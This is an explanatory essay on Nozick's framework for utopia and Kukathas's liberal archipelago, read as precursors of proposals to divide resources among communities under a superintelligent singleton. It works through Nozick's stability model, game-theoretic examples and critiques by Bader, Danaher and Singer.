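# Nozick's framework for utopia and the liberal archipelago as precursors of dividing resources under a superintelligence

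## What it means to divide resources instead of agreeing on values

The framework for utopia and the liberal archipelago are ideas from political philosophy about how people who disagree over what makes a good society can live alongside one another. The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed the framework in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He doubted that any one community could be best for everybody, and concluded that utopia should be a setting in which people start, join and leave many different communities and nobody forces a single one on the rest. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), the political theorist Chandran Kukathas pictured a free society as a group of islands, in which many associations under separate authorities tolerate one another with no hierarchy of authorities above them.

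Some writers on AI have made similar proposals, in which a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, keeps the peace while people or groups live as they choose with their own shares of the world's resources. Eliezer Yudkowsky's Sysop Scenario of 2001 is an early example.

The proposals start from the idea that a superintelligence could end up with nobody able to oppose it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls that situation a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxes and who gets which territory. A world dictatorship could be a singleton, and so could a democratic world republic or a friendly superintelligent machine.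 An ordinary world government would not be one if there were independent space colonies within reach of Earth. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form some kind of singleton.

Suppose that he is right, that the singleton is a machine, and that it will do what its makers ask. The makers then have to decide whose idea of a good world it should serve. They could have it merge everyone's values into a single ranking of possible worlds and bring about the top-ranked one. Or they could have it give each party a share of the resources to use according to its own values.

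### Three people who want different societies

Ruth wants to live in a religious town where the law covers diet, dress and the day of rest. Carlo wants a commune without private property. Mei wants a market town with no official creed and as few rules as possible. Each of them has a second choice and something they could not stand, and their feelings about living in each place, scored out of ten, look like this:

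| | Religious town | Commune | Market town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Carlo | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Mei | 4 | 0 | 10 |

Majority voting produces no winner, because Ruth and Mei prefer the religious town to the commune, Ruth and Carlo prefer the commune to the market town, and Carlo and Mei prefer the market town to the religious town. Adding up the scores produces a tie, with every society at 14. If Mei scored the religious town at 5 instead of 4, it would win with 15, but Carlo would then spend his life in a society he scored at zero. Whichever society won, one of the three people would be in that position.

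If the three people split the land equally, each can build the society they wanted on their third. A smaller territory is probably a bit worse than a large one, so each person's score drops by one point to 9. The total is 27, and nobody lives in a society they reject.

That comparison slightly favored division, because the combined ranking had only three worlds to choose from, each with one society in it. If "three towns side by side" had been on the list, the same adding-up would have put it first, 27 to 14. A system that combines values can therefore end up dividing resources, and the two approaches differ mainly in what the system has to know and decide. To combine, it has to learn what Ruth, Carlo and Mei each want and put their wants on a common scale, which means deciding that Mei's 10 counts for as much as Carlo's 10. The philosopher Ralf Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, a close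 study of Nozick's argument, found this a serious obstacle because, without moral assumptions, it is not at all clear how much weight each person's preferences should get. To divide, the system doesn't need to know what goes on in Ruth's town, but it does have to decide how big her portion is, which is also a moral decision.

Even people who agree widely on values may not all pick the same society. John Danaher, a philosopher who reconstructed Nozick's argument in *What is Utopia?* (2016), pointed out that two people can agree that career and family both matter and still disagree about which comes first. The world that suits one will then not quite suit the other. Full agreement would make division pointless. Bostrom allowed for a singleton that forms because all sufficiently advanced cultures come to accept the same goals, and Bader noted that if everyone had the same preferences, Nozick's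 reasoning would imply a single community.

### Wishes about how other people live

The scores in the table measure how each person feels about the society they live in. Suppose instead that Ruth cares about the whole world. She thinks the market town corrupts the children who grow up there, and its existence pains her, so her own town no longer satisfies her, however well it runs.

Bader distinguishes preferences about the community one belongs to from preferences about how other people live. The first kind can, in principle, all be satisfied at once. The second cannot, because satisfying one person's often means frustrating another's. Dividing resources serves the first kind and sets the second aside. Bader defends this by arguing that utopia has to be best for each person, so only preferences that can be satisfied together count towards it. That follows if one accepts this definition of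 utopia, but I doubt it would persuade Ruth, who believes that children across the valley are coming to harm and is told that her concern is the kind that doesn't count.

The arithmetic also changes if all three care about what happens to the world's resources as a whole, and value each part in proportion to its size. Under division, Ruth values a third of the world at 10, a third at 4 and a third at 0, which averages about 4.7. Carlo and Mei get the same average, so the total is back to 14. Division still has the advantage that nobody ends up at zero, but the big gain is gone. That gain came from assuming that people mostly want a good life among like-minded neighbours, and that a third of the world is nearly as good for that purpose as all of it. Many people probably are like that, but a few people who want as much of the universe as possible to follow their ideal could matter a great deal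 if a superintelligence can carry out their wish.

### Why not just add everything up?

Nozick refused to add up scores at all because people are separate, each with one life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he held that a person may sensibly accept some pain now for a larger benefit later, because the same person gets both. In society, however, he held that "no moral balancing act can take place among us." If Carlo loses and Ruth gains, there is no larger being that experiences both.

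The encyclopedia also gives a good reply to Nozick. Someone can add up benefits across people without believing in a giant social person. They can hold that it is rational to make losses as small as possible, whoever bears them, and that weighing pain against benefit within one life is the special case with only one person. Nozick then has to argue that such balancing is rational only within a life.

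One of Bader's cases shows what is lost under each view. A community cannot survive without one particular member, who would rather live elsewhere. Forcing that person to stay would let many people keep the community they consider ideal, but it would take away one person's freedom. A system that maximizes total satisfaction would force the member to stay, while a system that divides resources would let the member leave and the community fold. Anyone who finds the first outcome monstrous has a reason to prefer division, but the second outcome also leaves people worse off, possibly many of them.

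### The terms

A *share* is the part of total resources assigned to one person or group to use as they choose. Ruth's third of the land is her share.

The *protector* is whatever enforces the rules between communities, whether a state, an agency or a superintelligence. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick gave this role to the minimal state, which enforces contracts and prohibitions on aggression and theft. A singleton could also fill it. Bostrom imagined a superintelligent machine that people would hardly notice in daily life because it enforced only certain background conditions, such as security. This machine can be read as a protector, but other forms of singleton would run everybody's life in detail.

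*Exit* means leaving a community. In a stronger sense, it also requires having somewhere to go and the means and knowledge to get there. If Ruth's grown daughter may legally leave the religious town but owns nothing and has never heard of the other two, she has exit only in the first sense.

A *spillover* is an effect of one community on another that the second did not agree to. For example, Mei's town dams the river, and the fields in Ruth's town dry up.

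### What has to be true for division to work

The example of the three towns is appealing because it rests on several unstated assumptions. Applying Nozick's or Kukathas's design to a superintelligence requires the same assumptions.

People must be able to leave their communities, and Kukathas's theory relies heavily on this. Andrew Norton's 2003 review, *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, summarised his view as giving minority groups no special rights but letting them run themselves illiberally, since members who dislike it can leave. Elvio Baccarini and Julija Perhat share Kukathas's wish to protect freedom of conscience, but they argued in *Living According to Conscience* (2021) that his theory fails to protect it adequately. A singleton adds a difficulty that neither Nozick nor Kukathas had to face, because someone might be able to move from one town to another but nobody could move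 beyond the singleton's control. Bostrom listed emigration among the things that limit the damage when a single state goes bad, and warned that a bad singleton would lack this check.

The protector must also limit itself to a few tasks. In Nozick's theory, the state does so because doing more would violate people's rights. A singleton, by definition, has effective control over the major features of its domain, so anyone who proposes a superintelligent protector that only prevents violence and theft is assuming that it will refrain from doing things it easily could.

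The next assumption is that communities don't harm one another, or that the protector can deal with it when they do. Nozick began with imagined possible worlds, which, as Bader observed, are isolated from one another, unlike real associations. *The framework is libertarian but any community within it need not be* (2009), a post on the blog A Thousand Nations, makes the same objection more bluntly, saying that in real life spillovers can't be imagined away and somebody will have to settle the disputes. Each dispute gives the protector more to do, so this assumption is in tension with the previous one.

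The fourth assumption is that each person gets a third, which the example stated without giving a reason. Ruth's family may have farmed the whole valley for two hundred years. Carlo may have forty friends who want to live in the commune, while Mei is on her own. Equal shares per person, equal shares per community and letting everyone keep what they have would each divide the valley differently, and each has arguments in its favor.

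Neither book settles how resources should be divided. Nozick wanted a central authority to stop communities from seizing one another's people or assets, but, as Bader pointed out, he did not explain what counts as a community's assets, and his argument about utopia does not supply an answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats his failure to spell out how people first come to own things as a serious problem for his wider theory. Kukathas's islands are jurisdictions, which define who governs whom but not how much each island should have. Existing states could sometimes leave this question open, since they mostly inherited a distribution and argued about changes to it. A singleton that hands out territory has to start from some rule, even if the rule is to leave everything where it is.

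### Influence and resemblance

An AI proposal can resemble the work of Nozick and Kukathas without being influenced by it. Showing influence requires evidence such as a citation, a borrowed term or an author's own account of where an idea came from. A shared structure is not enough, because people who face the same problem often arrive at similar answers independently.

Kukathas's book appeared in November 2003, so it cannot have shaped a proposal from 2001, although he had been publishing on the subject for over a decade and someone could have read the earlier work. Bostrom's machine that quietly handles security and other minimal tasks of government sounds a lot like Nozick's minimal state, but the short reference list in his note includes neither Nozick nor Kukathas. As an Oxford philosopher, Bostrom very likely knew Nozick's book, and it may have influenced him, but the note is evidence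 only of a resemblance.

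## Nozick's model of utopia as a world nobody wants to leave

Nozick began his chapter on utopia by conceding that the minimal state looks pale next to the dreams of utopian writers. He then asked what would make a world a utopia. The best possible world for one person won't be quite the best for another, so he couldn't simply define utopia as the best of all possible worlds. He wanted a sense in which a world could be the best imaginable for each person living in it.

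### Imagining a world and letting people leave it

Nozick asks you to imagine any world you would like to live in. You can leave out people who are alive now and include people who have never existed. Everyone in your world then has the same power. They can stay, or they can imagine a world of their own and move there, and the inhabitants of that world can do the same. If people leave your world, you can carry on without them or abandon it and imagine another. Nozick asks whether this would go on forever, or whether some worlds would be stable, with all of their original inhabitants choosing to remain.

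Nozick called a world stable if none of its inhabitants can imagine another world that they would rather live in and that they believe would last if everyone there could leave too. He called a world an "association" if all its inhabitants may leave for any other association they can imagine, and an "east-berlin" if some of them may not. Bader defines a utopia as any stable world.

The condition depends on what people believe. Someone who wrongly thinks that a better world would soon collapse has no reason to move there, so pessimism can make a mediocre world stable.

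Suppose you imagine a world in which you are an absolute monarch and live off everyone else's work. Your subjects would be better off in a world with everyone but you, and since they can imagine that world, they leave. The same goes for any group whom the rest would be better off without. Nozick's general condition is that an association is stable only if no smaller group within it could make all of the group's members better off by forming a separate association.

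Game theorists call the set of outcomes that pass this kind of test the *core*. Nozick pointed out the connection in a footnote and cautioned that a group might stay put because its members couldn't agree on how to divide the gains from leaving, or because there were so many overlapping groups that nobody knew which to join. He also warned that economists' theorems about the core don't carry over directly, because his model is in some ways more complicated than the ones they studied.

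### Why you cannot write in what people want

A creator could easily cheat by imagining a world of slaves who want nothing more than to be slaves in exactly that world. They would never leave, because they would think nowhere else was better. If this were allowed, any world could be stable, and we could learn nothing about a world from the fact that nobody wanted to leave it.

Nozick therefore ruled that you may not describe a world so that it logically follows that its inhabitants most want to live in it, or that they most want to live with a certain kind of person and will do whatever that person says. He extended this to second choices, third choices and so on. He didn't try to list every such trick, since he could ban each new one when somebody thought of it, as long as the number of tricks was finite.

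A creator can get around a purely logical rule by specifying the inhabitants' upbringing instead of their wants. If, according to a theory of conditioning, a certain upbringing produces people who crave obedience, the creator can give it to every inhabitant. Nozick therefore also banned descriptions that the creator knows will causally lead to the forbidden wants. He allowed descriptions that lead to them without the creator's knowledge, because nobody can exploit an effect they don't know about. Bader suggests a simpler solution: generate the population at random so that no creator can rig it.

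The rule is harder to apply to actual people. In *What is Utopia?*, Danaher imagines someone whose overbearing mother drilled a wish to be a professional dancer into them until they adopted it as their own. It seems odd to call a world the best one for them because it satisfies that wish. Danaher considers requiring that people's judgments be authentic, but notes that there is no real agreement about what makes a preference authentic. Anyone who thinks that all our desires have outside causes may not see a sharp line between desires instilled by other people and desires that developed naturally. Nozick's rule avoids this debate because it depends only on what the creator knows, which works when each world has one creator. A real religious town has founders, parents and teachers, and some of them may know very well that the way they raise children makes those children want to stay.

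Nozick remarked that utopian writers put great emphasis on molding the young because people brought up in the ordinary way would not fit the perfect society. He himself required that the inhabitants of utopia be close enough to us to seem like part of the same family, perhaps our grandchildren.

He also allowed creators an exception that weakens the rule. They may not imagine people who want to serve them, but they may imagine people who accept a general principle for dividing things up, even if it happens to favor the creator. Everyone in the world has to accept the principle, because anyone who rejected it would leave for a world whose people shared their own principle. Nozick conceded that some of these principles might be atrocious, so a world can pass his test even if most outsiders would find it appalling.

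### Why nobody takes more than they add

Suppose you have imagined a world, and its other inhabitants are deciding whether to leave you behind. Nozick noticed that they would face the same decision if they already lived together without you and you asked to join. In both cases they want to know whether they are better off with you or without you. You can therefore find out which of your worlds would keep its people by asking which groups would let you in, and on what terms.

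To keep things simple, Nozick treated each group as if it had a single set of preferences. It will admit you only if

what its members gain from your presence ≥ what they give up to have you.

The right-hand side measures what you *take*, which is how much the group values the things it gives you. The inequality limits only this amount, which can differ from what you *get*, or how much membership is worth to you.

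A group won't offer you more than it gains from your presence, and competition is supposed to push offers up to that maximum. If a group would gain 100 from your presence and offers you 60, a similar group can offer 70 and still gain, and another can offer 80. The groups can't agree to keep offers low, because you can always imagine another group outside the agreement. Bidding continues until you receive your *marginal contribution*, which is all that the others gain from your presence.

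Nozick compared this with firms competing to hire a worker. He welcomed the comparison because it let him apply economists' theory of competitive markets to utopia. Prices are indeterminate in a market with infinite supply and infinite demand, so he let each person imagine only finitely many companions at a time. He concluded that in every stable association people receive their marginal contribution, apart from any gifts they make, unless they all accept some other principle of distribution.

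The argument for the maximum is strong, because the others have a reason to leave if you take more from them than you contribute. The claim that everyone reaches the maximum is much weaker, as a group of three shows.

### Three people dividing 90

Ida, Tom and Wen play music at weddings. The trio earns 90 a night, any two of them earn 50 without the third, and nobody earns anything alone.

If they split the money evenly, each gets 30. Any two players then have 60 between them but would earn only 50 as a duo, so at least one of them would lose by leaving. The even split is stable, and so is any other split in which nobody gets more than 40. If Ida took 45, Tom and Wen would have 45 between them but could earn 50 without her. Her limit of 40 is her marginal contribution, the 90 the trio earns minus the 50 the others could earn on their own.

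But Tom and Wen also add 40 each, so the three marginal contributions total 120, and there is only 90 to divide. The three can't all receive their marginal contributions, even though no group has any reason to leave the even split.

Now suppose that wedding guests don't notice when a player is missing, so a duo also earns 90. Starting from the even split, Ida and Tom can drop Wen and take 45 each. Wen can then offer Ida 50 to leave Tom, keeping 40 for herself. Tom, who now has nothing, can offer Wen 45 to leave Ida, and so on. However they split the money, some pair can do better.

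Adding up what each of the three pairs receives counts every player twice, so the total is 180, an average of 60 per pair. If every pair can earn more than 60 on its own, at least one pair would gain by leaving.

| A duo earns | Each player adds | All three contributions together | Splits that are stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 120 | any in which nobody gets more than 40 |
| 60 | 30 | 90 | only 30 each |
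| 90 | 0 | 0 | none |

In this example, people receive exactly what they add only in the middle row, where the three contributions happen to sum to the trio's earnings. Nozick's model has many more groups, all bidding for Ida, Tom and Wen, but that doesn't solve the problem. Other duos with an empty place might offer Ida 40, but they would be left with 25 each, and they could also imagine a group that paid them 40.

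Nozick himself asked whether everyone would fill their world with the people who appreciated them most, and whether there could be a group whose members appreciated each other more than any other possible group would appreciate them. If no such group is possible, there might be no stable worlds.

### Rival worlds that would not last

Nozick replied that a group only has to value Ida more than every other stable group would, not more than every other possible group would. A duo that promises her 40 and gives its own members 25 doesn't count if those members would soon leave.

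This explains stability in terms of stability, and Nozick admitted that such a circular explanation was inadequate. He could have defined a stable group as one that will last, but he thought this definition was too loosely connected to existing theory for him to prove anything interesting with it, such as that stable groups exist.

Nozick also gave a case in which no finite community is stable. Suppose that above a certain size, a community of n people produces n² units of utility, a measure of how well off people are, and shares them equally. Ten people produce 100 units and get 10 each, while eleven produce 121 and get 11 each, so everyone always wants to move to a larger community.

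Bader thinks that the circularity is harmless. To find out whether a world is stable, you look for worlds that its inhabitants would prefer. If there aren't any, it is stable. Otherwise, you run the same test on each of those worlds, and so on. Bader accepts that the list of conditions may never end. He adds that stable worlds can exist only if there is an upper limit to how good worlds can get, which he finds plausible because the model compares only their institutions.

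This works well when the search ends at a world that nobody wants to leave, since you can then work backwards from it, but less well when the search leads back to where it started. Suppose that Ida and Tom can share a house in which she makes the rules or one in which he does. Each would rather make the rules, but both prefer either house to any other world they can imagine. If Tom's house would not last, Tom has nowhere better to go and Ida's house is stable. If Ida's house would not last, Tom's house is stable for the same reason. Both answers fit the definition, which gives no way to choose between them. If preferred worlds counted whether or not they would last, neither house would be stable.

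Nozick mentioned that game theorists had faced similar problems about stable coalitions and only partly solved them. The closest parallel is probably John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *stable set*, although neither Nozick's passage on the circularity nor Bader's note on it makes the comparison. In their theory, one outcome beats another if some group can bring it about without outside help and everyone in that group prefers it. A stable set is a collection of outcomes in which no member beats another, and every outcome outside the collection loses to at least one inside it.

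When a duo earns 90, the musicians have such a set, made up of the three splits in which two of them get 45 each and the third gets nothing. Moving from one of these splits to another benefits only one musician, who can't make the change alone. Any other division of the 90 leaves at least two musicians with less than 45, and those two can form a duo and take 45 each. If Ida and Tom have 45 each, Wen can offer Ida 50 and keep 40, but that deal is outside the set, and Tom can break it by offering Wen 45. We can disregard Wen's offer because the deal wouldn't last, which is how Nozick wanted to treat rival worlds.

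Stable sets have problems similar to those of Nozick's definition. The musicians have other stable sets, including one in which Ida always gets 10 and Tom and Wen divide the remaining 80 in any way. Some games have no stable set, as the mathematician William Lucas proved. Nisan (2021), in *What is a VNM stable set, really?*, concludes from this that stable sets are inadequate for predicting what happens in games, and proposes a more general version that always exists, in which players can have different beliefs. This change is natural for Nozick's purposes too, since his inhabitants act on what they believe would last. The handbook chapter *Coalition Formation* (Ray and Vohra, 2013) covers farsighted players and a recursive definition of what it takes for a group to block an outcome.

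Nozick had another reason to expect some stable worlds, based on the difference between taking and getting. Suppose playing with two friends instead of one is worth an extra 20 to each musician. The others give up nothing to provide this, so it doesn't add to what anybody takes. An even three-way split of 90 is now worth 50 to each musician. A duo could earn the same 90, but at least one member would get 45 or less, so no duo would be better for both members, and the trio, which had no stable split before, now has one.

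For the same reason, Nozick thought that nobody would choose to be a "queen bee", surrounded by inferior people who depended on them. He expected stable associations to contain people with many different talents who enjoyed one another's excellence. This is partly a guess about what people prefer, since plenty of people would rather be the best fiddler in a village than the fourth best in a city. But his argument for stability requires only that people often gain more from company than others give up to provide it.

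### Why there are many utopias

Bader notes that because each world's own inhabitants judge whether it is the best one, a world can be best only for the people in it, not best in general. Nozick asked readers to imagine Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Picasso, Moses and many others living in the same utopia, and to consider whether it would be a city or farmland and whether people would marry, own property or practice a religion. He found it incredible that one set of answers could be best for all of them, and concluded that "utopia will consist of utopias". He argued that the minimal state comes closest to this in the real world, where moving is costly and communities interfere with one another.

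Nozick's conclusion doesn't require values to be a matter of taste. He allowed that each person might have an objectively best kind of life, as long as these lives differed too much for a single kind of community to suit them all. He also allowed that many kinds of life might tie for best.

On Bader's reading, people who share a utopia must have the same first choice of institutions, but they can disagree about everything else, including which of the alternatives is worst. Because a utopia is judged only by its institutions, it can also be a miserable place. A town where the harvest fails every year is still a utopia as long as no other institutions would suit its people better in those circumstances.

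Bader argues that having a variety of communities matters in this model only to the extent that people's preferences vary. If nobody wants to live in a commune, for example, nothing is lost by not having one.

The same dependence on preferences means that a utopia can change. Writers have usually pictured utopias as finished, since no change could improve the best possible world. Bader holds people's preferences fixed when he asks which institutions are best for them, but preferences can change later, and the best institutions change with them. A town that was a utopia for its founders might not be one for their grandchildren, even if the town itself had not changed.

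## Nozick's argument that the minimal state is the framework for utopia

Nozick first presented his ideas on utopia at a symposium in 1969, before he wrote the other nine chapters of his book, and he wanted the utopia chapter to be independent of them. In the earlier chapters he argued from individual rights that a minimal state is legitimate and any larger state is not. In the utopia chapter he put those rights aside and tried to justify the same minimal state by asking what kind of society could suit people who want very different lives. If he succeeded, someone who thinks he was wrong about rights would still have a reason to want a minimal state.

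### From imagined worlds to real communities

In Nozick's model, people can imagine a world and then move into it. He thought the nearest real equivalent was a society with a wide range of communities that people can join if the members will admit them, leave if they like, and reshape over time. He called this arrangement the framework and listed four ways it differs from the model.

We can't create the companions we want. Carlo's commune may need two hundred people to run a farm and a school, but only forty people alive may want to live in it. Real communities also interfere with each other. Finding out about other communities and moving to them takes time and money. Some communities may keep their members ignorant of the alternatives so that they won't leave.

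Nozick saw that these gaps might make the real version more than slightly worse than the imagined one, because when we can't meet all the conditions of an ideal, meeting as many as possible isn't always the best policy. A town that can't afford both a bridge and the road leading to it gains nothing by building the bridge alone. So he argued, without claiming proof, that the framework is better than arrangements even further from the model. His main reason was that people disagree about what matters, and more of them can get close to the life they want with many kinds of community than with one.

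Bader points out that Mei, unlike the inhabitants of an imagined world, may stay in the religious town because moving would use up her savings or because a guard at the gate would stop her. Her staying therefore doesn't show that the town suits her. Bader counts a real community as a utopia only if its members would still choose it when nobody was forcing them and moving cost nothing. A *meta-utopia* is a framework in which every community passes this test.

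### What the central authority has to do

Nozick's central authority protects communities from one another's attacks, judges the disputes they can't settle peacefully, and enforces each person's right to leave. He admitted that the right to leave raises hard cases. A community may have paid for a doctor's training because she agreed to practice there. Someone may walk out on a family, or leave to escape punishment for a crime. Nozick asked what such people owe and what they may take with them, but said only that the principles would be complicated.

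Children pose a still harder problem. Nozick wanted some way to ensure that they learn what other communities exist, but he recognized that their home community might think it important that they not hear about a place of great sexual freedom a hundred miles away. An authority that gives children this information against their parents' wishes is doing more than keeping the peace.

Nozick also left open who would choose the authority and how to keep it to its tasks. He wrote that he had nothing special to add to the standard literature on federations and on checks and balances. That was reasonable for a state, which other institutions can restrain, but that literature is much less useful for a protector that nobody can oppose.

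The only thing Nozick wanted to fix permanently was that the framework should be voluntary. Its details could change, and different regions could try slightly different versions. But he believed that a free system would let people sign away their own freedom, even by selling themselves into slavery.

### Unlibertarian communities in a libertarian framework

Communities inside the framework may do many things that Nozick thought no state should do, such as banning books, restricting their members' sex lives and interfering with people for their own good. He acknowledged that every community might be unlibertarian, and that there might be no working capitalist institutions anywhere, even though the framework would permit them.

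Carlo's commune can refuse to let a resident opt out of equal sharing, yet Nozick held that a nation must let its citizens opt out of redistribution. He argued that even if almost everyone chose communism and no other kind of community could survive, the last dissenter would have to conform, and nobody would be violating his rights, because he has no right to other people's help in living differently. Nozick therefore rejected the explanation that communes may refuse because people have more communities than nations to choose from.

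Nozick thought that a small community differs from a nation because its members meet face to face. Citizens of a nation may be unhappy to know that nonconformists exist somewhere, but members of a commune have to live alongside them. Members can also own their land jointly, which entitles them to set rules for it.

He then raised a case that this explanation doesn't settle. Suppose the villagers don't own their streets jointly, and most of them want to ban public nudity because it offends them. If they may do that, may they also make everyone wear a badge certifying that they gave part of their income to the needy, because people without badges offend the majority? Nozick said he couldn't resolve this.

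Nozick also worried about communities that change. It is much easier to avoid joining a town you dislike than to leave one where you have spent most of your life if it adopts rules you can't stand. He suggested that people joining a community could insist on a contract that compensates them if it departs from an agreed structure. This could work for Ruth if she joins as an adult, but her daughter was born in the town and never had a chance to bargain.

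### Is the framework inspiring?

Bader finds three arguments for the minimal state in the chapter but thinks that none establishes what Nozick wanted. He is a fairly friendly critic, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* lists his book on Nozick among the more sympathetic treatments.

The first argument responds to the complaint that a minimal state is too dull to be worth fighting for. On Bader's reconstruction, the minimal state is the real-world counterpart of the model, which generates utopias. Utopias are inspiring, so the minimal state should be inspiring too, since it lets a similar process run among real communities.

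However, people are inspired by the communities, not by the framework. Ruth may love her religious town without feeling anything for the arrangement that allows Mei's market town to exist across the valley. Bader points out that the framework will appeal to people who value choice or variety, but not to people who reject those values. This is a problem because the argument was not supposed to rely on any particular idea of a good life.

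The philosopher Jonathan Wolff makes a more practical objection in *Robert Nozick, Libertarianism, And Utopia*. He thinks that for many people who can't fend for themselves, such as the old, the sick and the poor, a minimal state with a completely free market is closer to a nightmare than a dream. Communities could look after their own members, as a kibbutz does, but they also decide whom to admit. In Nozick's model, a group has no reason to admit somebody who would take more from it than she adds, unless its members believe in doing so.

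Even if the framework is inspiring, that doesn't single out the minimal state, because people can also found communities and try out different lives under many larger states. According to Bader, someone who already accepts the minimal state for other reasons can still use the argument to explain why such a state need not be dull.

### The framework as common ground

Nozick observed that utopian thinkers expect good, rational people to freely choose the way of life the thinkers favor. These thinkers should therefore agree that the framework would be right for a society of good people, and most of them expect people to become good eventually. He made an exception for those who think corrupt people will never choose the best way of life and can never improve, so somebody will always have to impose it.

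Bader turns this into a stronger argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Everyone lives in a utopia when each person belongs to a community that they would not swap for any other they believe would last.
2. People could turn out to want any kind of community.
3. A state larger than the minimal state restricts what communities can be like.
4. For any such restriction, there could be people whose ideal community breaks it, and who therefore could not live in their utopia.
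5. The minimal state imposes no such restriction.
6. So the minimal state is the largest state under which everyone could live in a utopia, whatever they turned out to want.

Suppose a state with more than minimal powers requires every community to hold elections. If everyone wants elections anyway, the rule has no effect and the state does no more than a minimal one would. If Ruth wants priests to govern her town, the rule keeps her out of her utopia. Bader infers that any state in a fully achieved utopia would in practice do no more than a minimal state. He concludes that nobody should oppose the minimal state in principle, although they can say that people aren't ready for it yet.

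This concession is smaller than it sounds. Everyone can agree that a town where nobody falls ill doesn't need a hospital without wanting to close their own.

### Existentialists, missionaries and imperialists

Nozick distinguished three attitudes people can take toward spreading their preferred way of life. As an *existential* utopian (Bader writes "existentialist"), Ruth would want there to be a religious town for those who wish to live in one. As a *missionary*, she would want everybody to live that way but would use only persuasion. As an *imperialist*, she would be willing to force them.

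Existentialists can support the framework wholeheartedly. Missionaries can support it too, because they want converts who have chosen freely, although they won't see much merit in the variety it allows. Nozick expected imperialists to oppose it as long as anybody disagreed with them.

Danaher concluded in *What is Utopia?* that a meta-utopia has no room for imperialist communities, which makes it less neutral than it first appears. Bader thinks this kind of objection confuses imperialist communities with imperialist behavior. Imperialists may found a community, run it as they please and keep wishing to conquer their neighbors, but they may not invade them. Their community can still be a utopia by Bader's test, since there is no other they would rather live in.

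They would, however, rather their town were in a world where they could conquer their neighbors or where everyone already agreed with them. Bader accepts this but sets their wish aside, as he would Ruth's distress about the market town, because wishes about how other people live can't all be satisfied together. He also sets aside wishes about the framework itself, since there is only one framework and people may want different ones. Unless we pick and choose arbitrarily, the largest group that remains is preferences about one's own community. Bader concludes that the minimal state is the most extensive state under which all preferences of this kind could be satisfied, whatever they were.

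In *Stability and Utopia*, Mark Fowler found nothing both new and good in Nozick's theory. He objected, as Bader quotes him, that in the eyes of the communities "the minimal state is forcing its ideals on them." Bader largely agrees, since any framework imposes its ideals on people who would prefer another, and having no framework would please only anarchists. But he thinks the minimal state is special because its ideals don't conflict with anyone's wishes about their own community.

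That is an advantage, but it means the framework is neutral only between ways of living in a community. It is not neutral about how communities should relate to one another, which is what imperialists and many people who would never call themselves imperialists care about.

Leaving out preferences about the framework also makes it harder to object to some taxes, a consequence Nozick would not have liked. Suppose the state taxes every community a little to pay the moving costs of people who want to live elsewhere. The religious town, the commune and the market town would be slightly poorer but could all carry on as before. Mei may object to the tax, but if she objects to what the state does, that is a preference about the framework and doesn't count. She could reply that she wants a town that keeps everything it earns, which is a preference about her own community. Who is right depends on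 whether the town owned all its earnings in the first place, which the utopia argument doesn't settle.

### Does the ban on conquest need a moral premise?

Nozick promised not to rely on moral arguments for liberty in the utopia chapter. Bader reports that the philosophers Simon Hailwood and Eric Mack accused him of covertly relying on moral considerations to deal with imperialists. Hailwood's 1996 book on Nozick, which includes a chapter called *Utopian Neutrality*, discusses a related difficulty. According to the synopsis on the bookseller Blackwell's site, the book covers how hard it is to justify neutrality between ideals, except on practical grounds, without already favoring one of them.

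Bader replies that no moral premise is needed. If imperialists force Carlo into their town, he doesn't live in the community that is best for him, so the result isn't a utopia. The ban on conquest follows from defining utopia as best for each person in it.

The logic is sound, but imperialists can ask why a utopia has to be best for everyone, including people they regard as heretics. That question is hard to answer without making the moral claim that each person matters. Bader's reply therefore moves the moral premise into the definition of utopia, where it is easier to overlook.

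In an earlier chapter, Nozick answered a similar charge, that a minimal state is biased because it protects owners against people who would benefit from taking their property. He pointed out that a ban on rape benefits potential victims at the expense of potential rapists, but nobody sensible calls it biased, because people's right to control their own bodies independently justifies the ban. He argued that the minimal state's rules also have an independent justification. This is a better answer than Bader's for anyone who accepts Nozick's theory of rights, but it doesn't help in an argument designed for people who don't.

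### A ceiling with no floor

The common-ground argument limits how much a state may do, but Bader points out that it sets no minimum. If Ruth, Carlo and Mei got along with no state at all, each could live in the community they liked best, and the argument would give them no reason to set up a state. An agency that protected only its paying customers would also be compatible with utopia. Nozick needed the argument to show that the minimal state is the right size, but at most it rules out larger states.

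Bader has a more disturbing objection. Suppose that ninety-nine of a town's hundred residents think it is the best place they could be, and the hundredth has somewhere better in mind. If she leaves, the town is a utopia, because everyone remaining is content. By the same test, it is also a utopia if the others kill her, because the test covers only the people who exist at the time. The town would also pass if they brainwashed her into loving it.

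For the same reason, the argument allows some kinds of force against the living. Bader notes that people can be in their ideal community even if they were taken there by force, as long as they now want to stay. The argument also allows a rule against leaving, which does no harm until somebody wants to leave.

Nozick could say that killing and kidnapping violate people's rights, but that would rely on the chapters this one was supposed to do without. The two parts of the book also conflict in places. For example, suppose a doctor promised to practice in the town that trained her and now wants to leave. Nozick's theory of rights may allow the town to hold her to the contract, while the utopia argument requires it to let her go, because she no longer lives in the community that is best for her. Bader concludes that the chapter works best as extra support for a minimal state that Nozick has already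 justified in terms of rights. Anyone who uses the framework without Nozick's theory of rights needs another basis for prohibiting killing.

### Singer and the question of who judges

The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books in *The right to be rich or poor* (1975). According to Bader, Singer objected that the framework takes too little account of the historical circumstances in which people make their choices. Suppose a family has worked in a mining town for three generations because a landowner drove their ancestors off their farm. They may now prefer the town to anywhere else they can think of, and by Nozick's test it would then be their utopia.

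Bader replies that Singer judges people's preferences by an outside standard, while Nozick uses those preferences as the standard. This defends the consistency of Nozick's approach, but a brainwashed town passes the test because there is nothing further to check its preferences against. Anyone troubled by the brainwashing has some reason to side with Singer.

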